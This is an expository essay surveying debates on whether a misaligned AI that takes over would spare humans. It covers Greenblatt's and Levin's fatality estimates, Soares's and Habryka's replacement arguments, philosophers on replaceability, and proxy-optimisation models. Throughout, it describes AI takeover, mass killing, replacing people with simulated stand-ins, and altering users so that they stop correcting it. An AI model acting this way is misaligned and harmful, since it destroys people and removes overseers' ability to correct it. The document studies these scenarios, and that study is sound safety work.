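Vladimir Nesov, who also commented under Soares's post, started from non-intervention when defining pseudokindness. In his first approximation, the AI treats a person or society and its surroundings as a closed computation, gives it some computing power and lets it run indefinitely. Because nothing gets in from outside, nothing outside can manipulate the people. The next step is to work out which influences the AI can let through a protected boundary without corrupting what is inside. Nesov argued that framing the problem in terms of preferences encourages an AI to intervene wherever it could produce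 more value, whereas framing it in terms of boundaries leads the AI to offer acceptable options and avoid manipulation.

This addresses much of what worried Soares. An AI that leaves people alone doesn't need a theory of what they want and has no satisfaction score to raise by altering them, so the shy man keeps both his anxiety and his family.

Protecting people from outside threats does not protect them from each other or from their own mistakes. Nesov acknowledged this and pointed out that humanity's present danger from AI did not come from outer space. The copied brains in the supplement's list are almost exactly his first approximation, and they end up under permanent dictators. To prevent this, an AI needs some view of which internal disasters to stop, which brings back some of the earlier questions about people's interests. It also has to decide where to put the boundary. Putting it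 around the Earth means giving up half a billionth of the Sun's light, while putting it around a simulation takes far less but requires copying people who may not want to be copied.

### Whether understanding people leads to caring about them

Christiano suspected that concern for other people's preferences is natural. Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), published a few months before the exchange, suggests how a mind might come to have it. It proposes that people predict what others want by simulating them, and that caring about someone means also finding it rewarding in itself when the simulated person gets what they want. Sotala had a friend who collected ball-jointed dolls. He had no interest in dolls, but when she found a new one, he simulated her pleasure, and that pleased him.

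Sotala argued that people need the simulation anyway, for almost any kind of cooperation. Two people carrying a table across a room can decide who takes which end without speaking, because each has a rough model of what the other would agree to. An AI that follows instructions well also has to model what people want. It would then have most of what it needs to care about them, so making AI more capable would also do much of the work of making it kind. Sotala was disagreeing with Soares's earlier essay *Niceness is unnatural*, which argued that human niceness depends heavily on details of our ancestors' environment. Sotala agreed that those details determine when people feel kind and when they feel envious or afraid, but he thought the basic drive was simple.

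One of his own examples shows why the extra component matters. A despot and a servant who hate each other can carry the table too. The servant models the despot closely to avoid punishment, but has no wish to see him happy. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason to expect training to add such a wish. In a comment on the post, one reader warned that kindness may feel simple only because the complicated brain circuitry behind it works out of sight. The reader suggested testing this by trying to write the drive as computer code and seeing how long the program gets.

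Sotala also suggested that an AI built very differently from humans might not find it easy to feel for them. Humans may find it easy to feel for each other because they model other people with the same brain structures they use for themselves. He countered that language models already simulate people decently, and that some autistic people come to understand others better than most people do, after having to build explicit models of them. He also thought an AI might care about the preferences of only one person or group.

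If the reward comes from the simulated friend's pleasure, this also creates a Goodhart problem, because a mind could get the reward by imagining a friend who is easily pleased. Sotala's concern is for his actual friend, since he would want to know if she lost interest in dolls. Without the same wish to have its model corrected, an AI would be working for simulated approval.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later suggested on a podcast that an AI that cares about all sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans. His reason was that minds tend to model others with the circuits they use to model themselves. If he is right, the supplement's paradise for nematodes, or at least for some more sentient and very numerous animal, becomes more plausible.

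### Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt took up the question in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. He described the notes as low-effort and very speculative. He guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50% of people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction.

He expected industrial expansion to be the greatest danger. Machines that multiply as fast as they can might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, and people would die unless the AI made an effort to save them. He thought moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Since the universe is expanding, a delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but he estimated the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Storing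 people as computer simulations might reduce the loss to nearer a trillionth.

Greenblatt put the chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%. The AI might care about them for their own sake, or it might save them because aliens it later meets could offer something in exchange for living humans. It might also expect distant parties who value human survival to do something it wants in return, even though it can never contact them. He gave a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or because several AIs were locked in an industrial race. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

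After some adjustments, he estimated a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. He added about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and 5% for killing during the takeover, for a total of about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expected 35% of people to die, which accounts for roughly the other half of his 50%.

These figures depend heavily on trade. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about humans, apart from any trade, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, on the condition that the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers them more for some other outcome. Soares, responding to the notes, thought the trading scenario was too specific for a probability that high. He also expected most versions of it to include a stage that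 people would call death, such as the AI storing copies of them to sell later.

Greenblatt defines death broadly. He counted copying people into computers without their consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He also counted an AI rewiring everybody's brain to approve of it. So the warped survivors whom Soares came to think possible could well count as dead under Greenblatt's definition, and some of the apparent disagreement between Soares and Greenblatt is about what to call the same outcome.

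John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expected a rogue AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He doubted that humans would sit passively while the oceans boiled. He thought they would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He argued that hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they collapse, after which deaths rise very quickly. He compared this with fatal airliner accidents, which commonly kill everybody aboard and rarely kill about half. He also thought a rogue AI might act irrationally, in which case being easy to spare would offer people little protection.

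Levin gave a 29% chance that humanity would go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8% that a superintelligence would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% that it would kill fewer than 1%. He put expected deaths given a takeover at about 89%. That figure follows if the first two outcomes are takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second: (0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37 is about 0.89. If he calculated it this way, he gave no weight to a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, which Christiano and Greenblatt think a little kindness could bring about. All these numbers are personal judgements, and there is no data on AI takeovers to check them against.

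### Whether slight concern earns a small share

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed the inference that an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. He wrote that if he valued peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents, he would just eat peaches rather than fill 1% of his pantry with apples. An AI that likes humans slightly but likes something else more might likewise give humans nothing. Even a billionth of its resources could be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, which it could use for the thing it likes more. The reader thought a slight preference for humans would affect what an AI did only if the AI had some further feature, such as a taste for variety.

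He added that long plans make matters worse. A model that chooses in a single step between a preserved Earth and something else might occasionally pick the Earth. If saving it takes many steps, the model has many chances to switch back to what it prefers.

Greenblatt answered that he was predicting a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources even after learning how much it had and how much it could do with that share. He thought people often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans, because it would have no reason to favour the creatures who were using the matter first.

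The reader replied that this describes humans and committees well but fits AI systems trained by reinforcement learning in general badly. How an AI's preferences combine matters as much as how strong they are. Greenblatt's evidence about people is also limited, since no human has ever had to choose between a village and a galaxy. Another participant pointed out that an AI could care about people and still ignore them if it cared equally about a vast number of other things.

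If small motives can affect what an AI does, that includes small motives that are bad for people. The first reader suggested that an AI might slightly prefer, for example, to maximise the Earth's economic growth, its beauty or the amount of rewarding work it provides for a personal assistant. An AI trained as an assistant might acquire the last of these preferences and keep a population with a steady supply of easily solved problems. Greenblatt thought that preferences that led an AI to kill people were possible but unlikely, and noted that an AI could keep people alive using few resources while doing something else with the planet.

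Another comment suggested that an AI could satisfy a wish for living humans with a cheap fake, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. A reader of Redwood Research's blog, who gave about a 1% chance to AIs sparing people because of preferences from training, made a similar prediction. He argued that getting an AI to care about humans themselves requires so much to go right that developers who managed it would probably also have prevented the takeover. If an AI with only traces of concern for humans took over, he expected the result to be low-fidelity simulated people who praise its work around the clock 99% of the time, a figure he admitted making up. Kindness as Christiano defines it excludes this outcome, because it is directed at weak agents who already exist, as people's concern for cows is directed at cows. But if messy preferences give kindness many chances to arise, as he argues,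 they also give many chances to concerns that simulated people would satisfy.

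## Existing people or improved replacements

A dairy farmer wants good cows, so when one cow's milk yield drops, he sends her to slaughter and rears a heifer in her place. He may have cared about cows all his life, but he cares about a kind of animal, and the heifer is now a better example of it. Several people who disagree with Christiano expect an AI's concern for humans to work like this. Put together from their separate remarks, the argument has four premises:

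1. An AI's concern for people picks out what it cares about by some criterion, such as being human, being happy, or having wishes and getting them.
2. A powerful AI can make things that meet the criterion better than existing people do, or equally well with fewer resources.
3. Unless the concern is for these particular people and what they want, it favours the new things.
4. The concern that training gives an AI, and that the AI keeps as it grows more capable, is unlikely to be for these particular people and what they want.

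If all four are true, an AI that cares about people has a reason to replace them or alter them to better meet its criterion, and the more it cares, the stronger that reason becomes.

### Puppets and better trading partners

People who expect an AI to leave humans alone often point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares responds that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented. He thinks cows have lasted partly because nobody can yet take one apart and reassemble it into something more useful, and that their numbers might collapse too once laboratories can grow meat. A much more skilled AI would stop trading with a person as soon as it could turn that person's atoms into a better trading partner.

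Soares accepts that an AI might keep humans alive because it likes them, as people do with many of the remaining horses, but only if it enjoys having humans around more than it would enjoy the puppets it could build from their bodies. The AI would be comparing a human with everything it could make from the same material, including things it had designed to be good company, while a horse owner compares a horse only with an empty paddock or, at most, another horse.

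Soares had made much the same point to Christiano as the reader with the peaches and apples. Even the trillionth of its resources that an AI might spare for people may go to something similar that it prefers. An AI that likes talking to humans could spend that trillionth on keeping eight billion people, who are often tired or busy, or on making eight billion talkers who are always available. The more closely the talkers resemble people in the respects the AI cares about, the less reason it has to keep the people.

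In the post's comments, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he doesn't count it as sparing anyone if the AI builds an optimised facsimile of humanity. Much of his disagreement with Christiano is therefore over what an AI would care about, rather than whether it would care at all.

### Editing the people who exist

An AI could also keep existing people and change them. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like conservationism. Some observers take these drives as proof that the AI is becoming humane. Once it is superintelligent, it preserves an edited, more palatable version of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people might change nature by removing the mosquitoes that kill children and making flesh-eating larvae at least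 give their victims an anaesthetic.

The comparison is less gloomy than it looks, because one of the two animals benefits. The animal with larvae inside it would presumably welcome the anaesthetic, so that edit is for its own sake, while the mosquito gains nothing. An AI that edited people for their own sake might cure their migraines. The supplement describes the risk that the AI's other preferences would decide the edits, which would put people in the mosquito's position.

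One participant in the discussion between Christiano and Soares accepted that humans optimised to an extreme might best satisfy an AI, but bet that they would still be people in the ways that mattered to him. If he is right, the result is far better than a galaxy of molecular smiley faces because it contains people with lives of their own, but it would do little for the people they replaced. A father told that a healthier and funnier girl will take his daughter's place would object even if he had no doubt that the new girl was a person.

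### An ideal human as the reference point

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought few of the optimised humans would count as human by his standards, though they might by the AI's. If an AI did extend consideration to something human-like, he expected it to start from its own ideal of a human, and to find that ideal much more worth being kind to than anybody now alive. He called the ideal a "superstimulus", a biological term for an exaggerated version of something that provokes a stronger response than the real thing. Gull chicks, for instance, peck more at a red stick with white bands than at a realistic model of their parent's head. Habryka speculated that a language model's ideal human might be a thought process much better suited than a person to producing internet text.

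Habryka allowed that an AI about as capable as a human might share Christiano's kind of kindness, though he thought it unlikely. He mainly argued that the kindness would not survive further thought. He suspected that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences" were confused concepts, which a superintelligence would replace with better ones. Wanting a continuous stream of consciousness, for example, seems clear enough until people can copy themselves and alter their memories. He thought it likely that, after enough reflection, he too would stop giving special consideration to creatures that happened to be alive at the time.

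Christiano described this as impartiality between creatures that exist and creatures that don't exist yet, an attitude he considered typical of utilitarians and very rare among everyone else. Habryka answered that impartiality wasn't the point. Someone from a pre-modern society might be amazed that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those future people would not feel they had callously given up part of their values. They would have learned enough to see that "gods" was not a good description of anything they cared about. An AI might look back the same way on its early concern for what humans want.

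This comparison is weak because people stopped feeding the gods after concluding that the gods didn't exist. No discovery will show an AI that people don't exist, though it might conclude that "what people want" is too muddled to act on. Christiano had also used gods as evidence for the opposite view. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he listed respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist among the things on which humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources, or about 100 dollars a year. Habryka said that he still liked the ancient gods and found them "pretty cool", but that is different from worshipping them. For example, a museum spends far more than 100 dollars a year looking after a statue of Zeus, but it doesn't make the sacrifices that his worshippers did.

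Greenblatt took Habryka to be implying that most humans, if they thought for long enough, would let humanity die out and use the resources for something else. He found this implausible. He could imagine agreeing to "wink out" copies of himself to free resources for a better purpose, but only because he would endorse the decision. He expected that he and most other people would want to keep alive anyone who preferred not to die.

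Habryka replied that Greenblatt had missed his point, which was that the ordinary notion of a preference has messy details that don't hold up when someone thinks harder about them. That describes a smoker who buys cigarettes while saying she wants to stop much better than it describes a healthy woman who says she doesn't want an AI to kill her. Another participant argued that the wish not to die is so simple and deep-rooted that almost any way of judging what people want should detect it. He added that humans often work hard to protect endangered species while doing almost nothing for individual animals' wishes. But that kind of protection would help humanity more than individual people, since a breeding programme can save a species even if every animal it started with dies.

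Somebody else pointed out that the AI would be in charge of its own reflection. If it foresaw that a process would turn it into something it now found horrifying, it would refuse, so an AI that started out at all kind would try to stay recognisably kind. The supplement mostly predicts the reverse, that this concern would disappear once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. The argument also depends heavily on the AI's foresight. Soares's shy man approved of every change on the way to his empty room, and an AI that revised its idea of kindness one sensible step at a time might not see where it was heading either.

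### Valuing a particular thing

Philosophers disagree about what could justify a concern for existing people, whether or not an AI would keep one. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when they could be replaced with something more valuable. This conservatism has little to do with party politics. Suppose a museum could make a somewhat better statue, but only by destroying a fine one. In a passage quoted in Jacob Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Cohen says that anyone who happily makes the exchange wrongly treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

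Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing something for reasons other than the amount or type of value in it. Someone can value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, as a widow prefers the ring her husband gave her to an identical one from the same shop. An AI could in principle value people in either way. Christiano mentioned that an AI might care a little about the civilisation that created it, and no improved replacement could have created that AI. Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their own requirements, and an AI with that attitude would be reluctant to alter anyone.

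But a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Cohen's bias as non-absolute, which limits the protection it offers. Suppose an AI values existing people 1.5 times as much as equally good newcomers. It will keep existing people if the newcomers are 20% better, but replace them if the newcomers are twice as good. Cohen's new statue is only somewhat better than the old one, whereas a superintelligence might be able to make something that scores many times higher than existing people by its own criterion.

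Reuben Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. An AI that counted people's history would give an existing person credit that no newcomer could simply copy. But it would still compare people by score, so a newcomer with enough other merits could come out ahead.

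Nebel's most relevant objection is that a principle protecting whatever valuable things exist would also protect a replacement once it had been made. Suppose All Souls, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, begins to admit undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the college could undo all this the next day, Cohen would surely want it to. But the principle gives the college some reason to stay as it now is and no reason to go back. An AI that followed the principle after editing humanity would likewise protect the edited version. To help the original people, the principle would have to specify a date before the editing, much as Hibbard's corrected formula used the values people held before the machine started.

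The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that the reason to preserve something depends on somebody valuing it. As Nebel explains the view, valuing involves attachment, and nobody can be attached to something that doesn't exist yet, so a proposed replacement starts at a disadvantage. That disadvantage may not last, because an AI might create new people for some other purpose, become attached to them, and gradually lose interest in the people it knew first.

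Nebel prefers to base the reason on what is good for the thing itself. He thinks value doesn't work like mass, which stays the same when someone swaps one three-gram weight for another. When a woman dies and a happier one takes her place, the first woman loses the rest of her life, and nothing the second woman gains makes up for that loss. Many philosophers also think that creating someone can't make her better off than if she had never existed. If they are right, the second woman's happiness is no reason, for her sake, to create her.

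Nebel's account also explains why some replacements are harmless. Nobody minds replacing a pleasant sensation with a more pleasant one, because pleasure matters for the sake of the person who feels it, and that person remains. An AI that valued people roughly as they value pleasant sensations would replace people just as readily.

### Whether a new life can make up for a death

Philosophers have debated replacement most thoroughly in the case of farm animals. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," because without bacon there would hardly be any pigs. Peter Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument in *Taking Life*, an excerpt from his book *Practical Ethics*. According to the argument, a farmer who kills a pig takes away the rest of its life, but if he then breeds another pig whose life is just as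 pleasant, the second pig's pleasure makes up for the loss.

Utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness, whoever has it, have to accept such replacement in principle. Singer says they treat animals like receptacles, where it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as somebody can pour the contents into another without spilling any. He warns readers not to take the metaphor too seriously, since pleasure can't exist apart from a conscious being. He also points out, awkwardly for meat eaters, that if only the number of happy beings matters, people ought to make way for a much larger number of smaller happy animals, such as mice. A superintelligence with the same aim would probably find beings even smaller and easier to please.

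Singer uses an example from Derek Parfit to show why it is too simple a solution to count only people who exist already or will exist whatever anyone decides. A pregnant woman learns that her child will have a disability unless she takes a harmless pill, and she doesn't take it. A second woman learns that any child she conceives now will have the same disability, but that if she waits three months her child will not. She doesn't wait. Both women seem to have done wrong, but the second woman's child can't complain, since waiting would have produced a different child. Explaining what the second woman did wrong requires giving some weight to people who might have existed instead, which is a step towards treating people as replaceable.

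Singer's own answer depends on whether a creature has wishes about its future. A creature that lives entirely in the moment has none for a painless death to frustrate, but a person who wants to finish a degree or see her children grow up loses something if she dies that another person's birth can't give back. An AI that applied this test carelessly might first alter people until they lived in the moment and then treat them as replaceable. The AI would need to apply the test before altering them, because they would have objected to the alteration.

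The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why, if satisfying wishes is what matters, creating and satisfying new wishes couldn't make up for frustrating existing ones. Singer replied that giving a thirsty man water is good, but making somebody thirsty so that you can give him water achieves nothing. He suggested treating every unsatisfied wish as a debit, which satisfying the wish only cancels. On this model, if an AI kills one woman who wants to live and creates a million people whose every wish it grants, the new people do nothing to offset her debit.

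Because nobody gets everything she wants, the debit view implies that every life ends with a small debit and that it would have been better if no one had ever been born. Singer avoids this conclusion by adding a second kind of value, which good lives have whether or not anyone wishes for them. The million newcomers then count for something, and he admits that it isn't easy to say how to weigh their value against the woman's wish to live. Leslie Francis, responding to the chapter, adds that a large enough credit might outweigh even a debit that nobody can cancel. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, Jeff McMahan (2025) rejects the debit view altogether but concludes on other grounds that persons are not replaceable.

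### Scanned and simulated people

An AI that gave people very little of its resources might run scans of their brains as software instead of keeping the Earth habitable. Christiano thought this possibility mattered if an AI gave people a trillionth of its resources, but he didn't think anyone would need to die if it gave them a billionth.

People disagree about whether being scanned counts as surviving. Soares reported that most people he meets doubt that an uploaded copy would be them. He thought most would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and someone later ran a backup of their brains. By contrast, when a commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated the chance of mass killing, they excluded cases in which an AI freezes everybody's brains and revives them later. Freezing keeps the original brain, though, while a scan makes something new. Greenblatt's definition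 of death depends on whether the person would accept being copied, so the same scanning programme could count as killing one person and saving another.

Suppose an AI scans a woman called Maria, destroys her body and starts a copy made from the scan. The copy remembers Maria's childhood and asks after her daughter. The daughter may feel that she has her mother back, or that she is talking to a very good likeness. If the AI cares about a certain set of memories and a certain character, it has lost nothing. Maria's own view is harder to guess. If the scan had left her unharmed, she would hardly have agreed to die just because the copy was doing well. But if she identifies with her memories and character, she might accept the scan when the alternative is that nothing of her survives.

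Even a perfect copy is therefore a stand-in rather than a survivor if Maria is right that she will die in the scanner. A rough copy is probably a stand-in on any view, because it doesn't preserve even her memories and character.

A copy that starts out perfect may become less accurate as an AI edits it. If the AI accepts a scan as Maria because it is close enough, it may also accept a slightly altered scan. If each edit keeps 99% of what matters about her, and the AI compares each version only with the one before, about 37% remains after a hundred edits (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The AI could stop this drift by comparing every version with the first scan, but that would also stop Maria from growing wiser or changing her mind, unless the AI could tell her own changes from the ones it had made.

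Software also makes replacement easier. The AI can run a thousand variants of Maria and keep whichever one is happiest, or ask them one by one to consent to a change until one agrees. That would be simulated approval, even though the variant who agreed might mean it sincerely. Others could also do the editing. If the AI sold the stored copies to aliens, which Soares considered plausible, the buyers would decide what to do with them.

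### Which premise each side rejects

Few people in these exchanges dispute premise 2, that a powerful AI could make things that meet its criterion better than people do. One commenter under Soares's post doubted that machines could take bodies apart for their atoms efficiently enough, because intelligence can't change the laws of physics. But an AI wouldn't need such machines to edit a scan or breed a more agreeable population.

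Another commenter there rejected premise 1, that an AI's concern works by a criterion for what the world should contain. AI systems that learn from human culture might instead come to respect the boundaries of other creatures. An AI with this respect wouldn't create humans if there were none, and it would protect a race of octopus people just as well. It would protect humans because they already exist, so an improved human would have no advantage.

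A participant in the argument with Habryka objected to premise 3, the claim that a general concern favours whatever meets its criterion best. The participant said that a nice person is not trying to be as nice as possible. For example, a man who carries his elderly neighbour's shopping doesn't look for someone who would be more grateful for the help. The participant agreed, however, that strong optimisation might later distort the AI's concepts, which was Habryka's worry. Cohen, Nebel and Singer can all accept premise 3, because it makes an exception for concern for particular individuals, and they argue for that exception.

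The main dispute is over premise 4, that an AI is unlikely to end up with such a concern. Christiano rejects it because he thinks messy preferences commonly lead to caring a little about whoever already exists, and Greenblatt rejects Habryka's claim that reflection would wear this concern away. Soares and Yudkowsky accept the premise but allow for an exception. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that people might one day build an AI whose goal refers specifically to humanity and to whatever humans are trying to do. They don't believe that today's training methods can produce one, and they expect the AI's notion of what counts as "humanity" to be one of the things that goes wrong.

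## Values left out and values given little weight: a budget model

An AI that keeps people alive has to use resources such as sunlight, land or computing power to do so. Much of the argument between Christiano and his critics is about how an AI would divide a limited budget of resources if it ignored some of what people value, or gave it very little weight. Simple mathematical models are useful for working out how the harm from leaving a value out compares with the harm from giving it little weight, and when something that needs fewer resources would replace a person, though they can't predict what a real AI will want.

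### What happens to the attributes a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute she cares about, such as her health or her free time. Her utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute has a minimum value. She gives the robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

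AI designers leave values out for much the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts, according to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with Gillian Hadfield. A couple hiring a builder don't list everything he mustn't do, because they can't foresee it all, long contracts are expensive to write, and some terms would cost too much to enforce. AI designers have similar problems, and nobody yet knows how to build some goals into a learning system. A court can fill the gaps in a contract later, when it knows more than the couple did at the start, but a robot has no court to fill the gaps in its goals.

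Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy score, and the robot will give up any amount of an omitted attribute for even the smallest gain in that score, so it could not have finished.

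Their example is a website that recommends videos and articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with plenty of variety and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

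| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

If the system shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up, which here is 1/(2s) for an attribute with value s. Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and only about 0.07 for variety, so trading some variety for revenue raises utility. When both attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and further trading no longer raises utility. The proxy still increases with revenue and engagement past that point, so the system continues until variety and well-being are gone.

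The damage stops at 14.1 only because variety and well-being can't go below zero. The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any utility level u, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to u or lower, whichever attributes the designers picked and whatever method the robot uses. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for that. If extra revenue is worth less and less compared with what it uses up, no amount of it can compensate for an endless fall in well-being.

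The result assumes that the robot pursues one proxy forever and that the attributes compete for the same resources. If the site could raise revenue without using the attention that supports well-being, it would have no reason to sacrifice well-being. The theorem also assumes that the proxy ignores some attributes completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) mentions a review by Neth, who found the model insightful but thought this assumption too narrow. A proxy can include everything people care about and still be simpler than their values.

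### Holding things constant and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that either of two changes to the model can prevent the loss. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy values the included attributes as the person does. But this restriction can leave the robot with little useful to do. In the table's starting position, variety and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units, and the other two are already divided between revenue and engagement in the best way, so a system that couldn't change variety or well-being would achieve nothing. The designers would also have to protect a long list of attributes that they had been unable to write down.

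The other change lets the person step in at regular intervals to review what has happened and then give the robot a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might immediately destroy a huge amount of variety for a tiny gain in revenue, so her safest choice is to switch it off before it starts. A guarantee also requires the robot to be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when the proxy gains from the resources this frees. If she then puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. She can repeat this many times, changing the proxy as different attributes become the most sensitive.

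Combining the two methods gets her to the best possible state. At each step the proxy contains only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the system holds the others constant. On the website this could take two rounds. The system first trades variety for revenue until both are at 5, which raises utility to 18, and then does the same with well-being and engagement, which raises it to 20. The proof assumes that utility has diminishing or constant returns, that the constraint has a similarly well-behaved shape, and that she can tell at every step which attributes matter most.

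Both the interactive method and the combination need someone to correct the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not to hinder people when they adjust the proxy. An AI that alters its users until they stop complaining breaks the second requirement, even if it obeys every new instruction. An AI that takes its corrections from simulated users also breaks it, unless the simulated users object to the same things as the real ones.

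### A small weight and a weight of zero

A value that an AI counts for very little can fare quite differently from one it ignores. Researchers working on AI systems that aim for a set level of success rather than a maximum have proposed a model in which this is easy to calculate. An AI does the shopping for a household. If the household's true weight on good j is w_j, the weights add up to 1, and the AI spends a fraction f_j of the budget on that good, the household's utility is

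Σ w_j ln f_j,

plus a term that depends only on prices and the size of the budget. The logarithm gives each good diminishing returns. The best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights, so that f_j = w_j. An AI with mistaken weights v_j spends in proportion to those instead, and the household loses

Σ w_j ln(w_j / v_j).

This is the KL divergence of the true weights from the AI's weights, and it is zero only if they are the same.

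Suppose the household values food and heating equally, so each has a true weight of 0.5. If the AI gives food 0.4 and heating 0.6, the loss is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.02. In this model, dividing the whole budget by some number costs the household the logarithm of that number, so each loss can be restated as a cut in a budget that the AI divides perfectly:

| AI's weight on food | Loss | Equivalent cut in the budget |
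|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| One millionth | 6.2 | 99.8%, leaving a 500th |
| Zero | Unlimited | Everything |

If the AI gives food a weight of one millionth and has £1,000 to spend, it buys a tenth of a penny's worth of food and the household starves. With a billion pounds, it spends £1,000 on food and the household eats well, though the house is far too hot. The loss compared with the best plan is still 6.2. This second case is close to Christiano's hope for an AI that cares slightly about people and controls the resources of a solar system. If the weight is zero, the AI buys no food, however large the budget.

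The logarithm makes this hope look better founded than it is, because it makes having none of a good infinitely bad. An AI with logarithmic values therefore never drops anything to which it gives some weight. If the value of each good instead rises in proportion to what the AI spends on it, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 lead it to spend everything on heating, the good with the larger weight. In an intermediate case, the value of each good rises with the square root of spending. The AI then spends in proportion to the squares of its weights, so a good with a weight of one millionth gets only about a trillionth of the budget. Anyone who expects an AI to care about people "a millionth as much" as about other things still has to say how quickly its returns from those other things diminish.

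The researchers also simulated the shopping model with random errors in the weights. They ranked 1,000 budget plans twice, once by the AI's weights and once by the true ones. When the AI typically misjudged each good's value by a factor of about 2.7, the plans it ranked higher were better on average, all the way to the top. When the typical factor was about 20, the plans improved up to roughly the 950th place, counting up from the worst, and then got sharply worse over the last fifty. An AI with errors that large would do better choosing a plan near the 95th percentile than the one it ranked best. If it knew exactly how unreliable its weights were, it could allow for the errors instead, but it might misjudge their reliability too.

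### People and stand-ins on the same budget

An AI's concern for people may accept something else in their place, whereas the shopping model assumes that money set aside for food buys real food. In this reference's own example, with invented numbers, an AI has a trillion units of resources and logarithmic values. It gives its concern for people a weight of one millionth, so it sets aside 1,000,000 units for that concern. Keeping a real person takes 1,000 units and scores 1 on the concern. A stand-in, perhaps a simulated person who always reports getting what she wants, takes 1 unit and scores 0.3.

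The AI could use its whole budget to keep 1,000 people, for a score of 1,000, or to make a million stand-ins, for a score of 300,000. It makes the stand-ins and keeps nobody, even though it values each stand-in at only 0.3 of a person. Each unit of budget adds 300 times as much to the score when it goes to stand-ins.

With ten times the budget, or about ten times the weight, the AI makes ten million stand-ins. Neither change brings back a single person, because the AI uses more resources but still makes the same thing with them.

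The AI would keep people if a stand-in scored less than 0.001, which is what a person scores per unit of the budget. With stand-ins still scoring 0.3, it would also keep people if each one took fewer than about 3.3 units, so it matters how much less of the budget the AI needs for someone who already exists than for making someone new. Even if the AI accepted only stand-ins that scored at least 0.9, each would have to take more than 900 units before the AI preferred real people.

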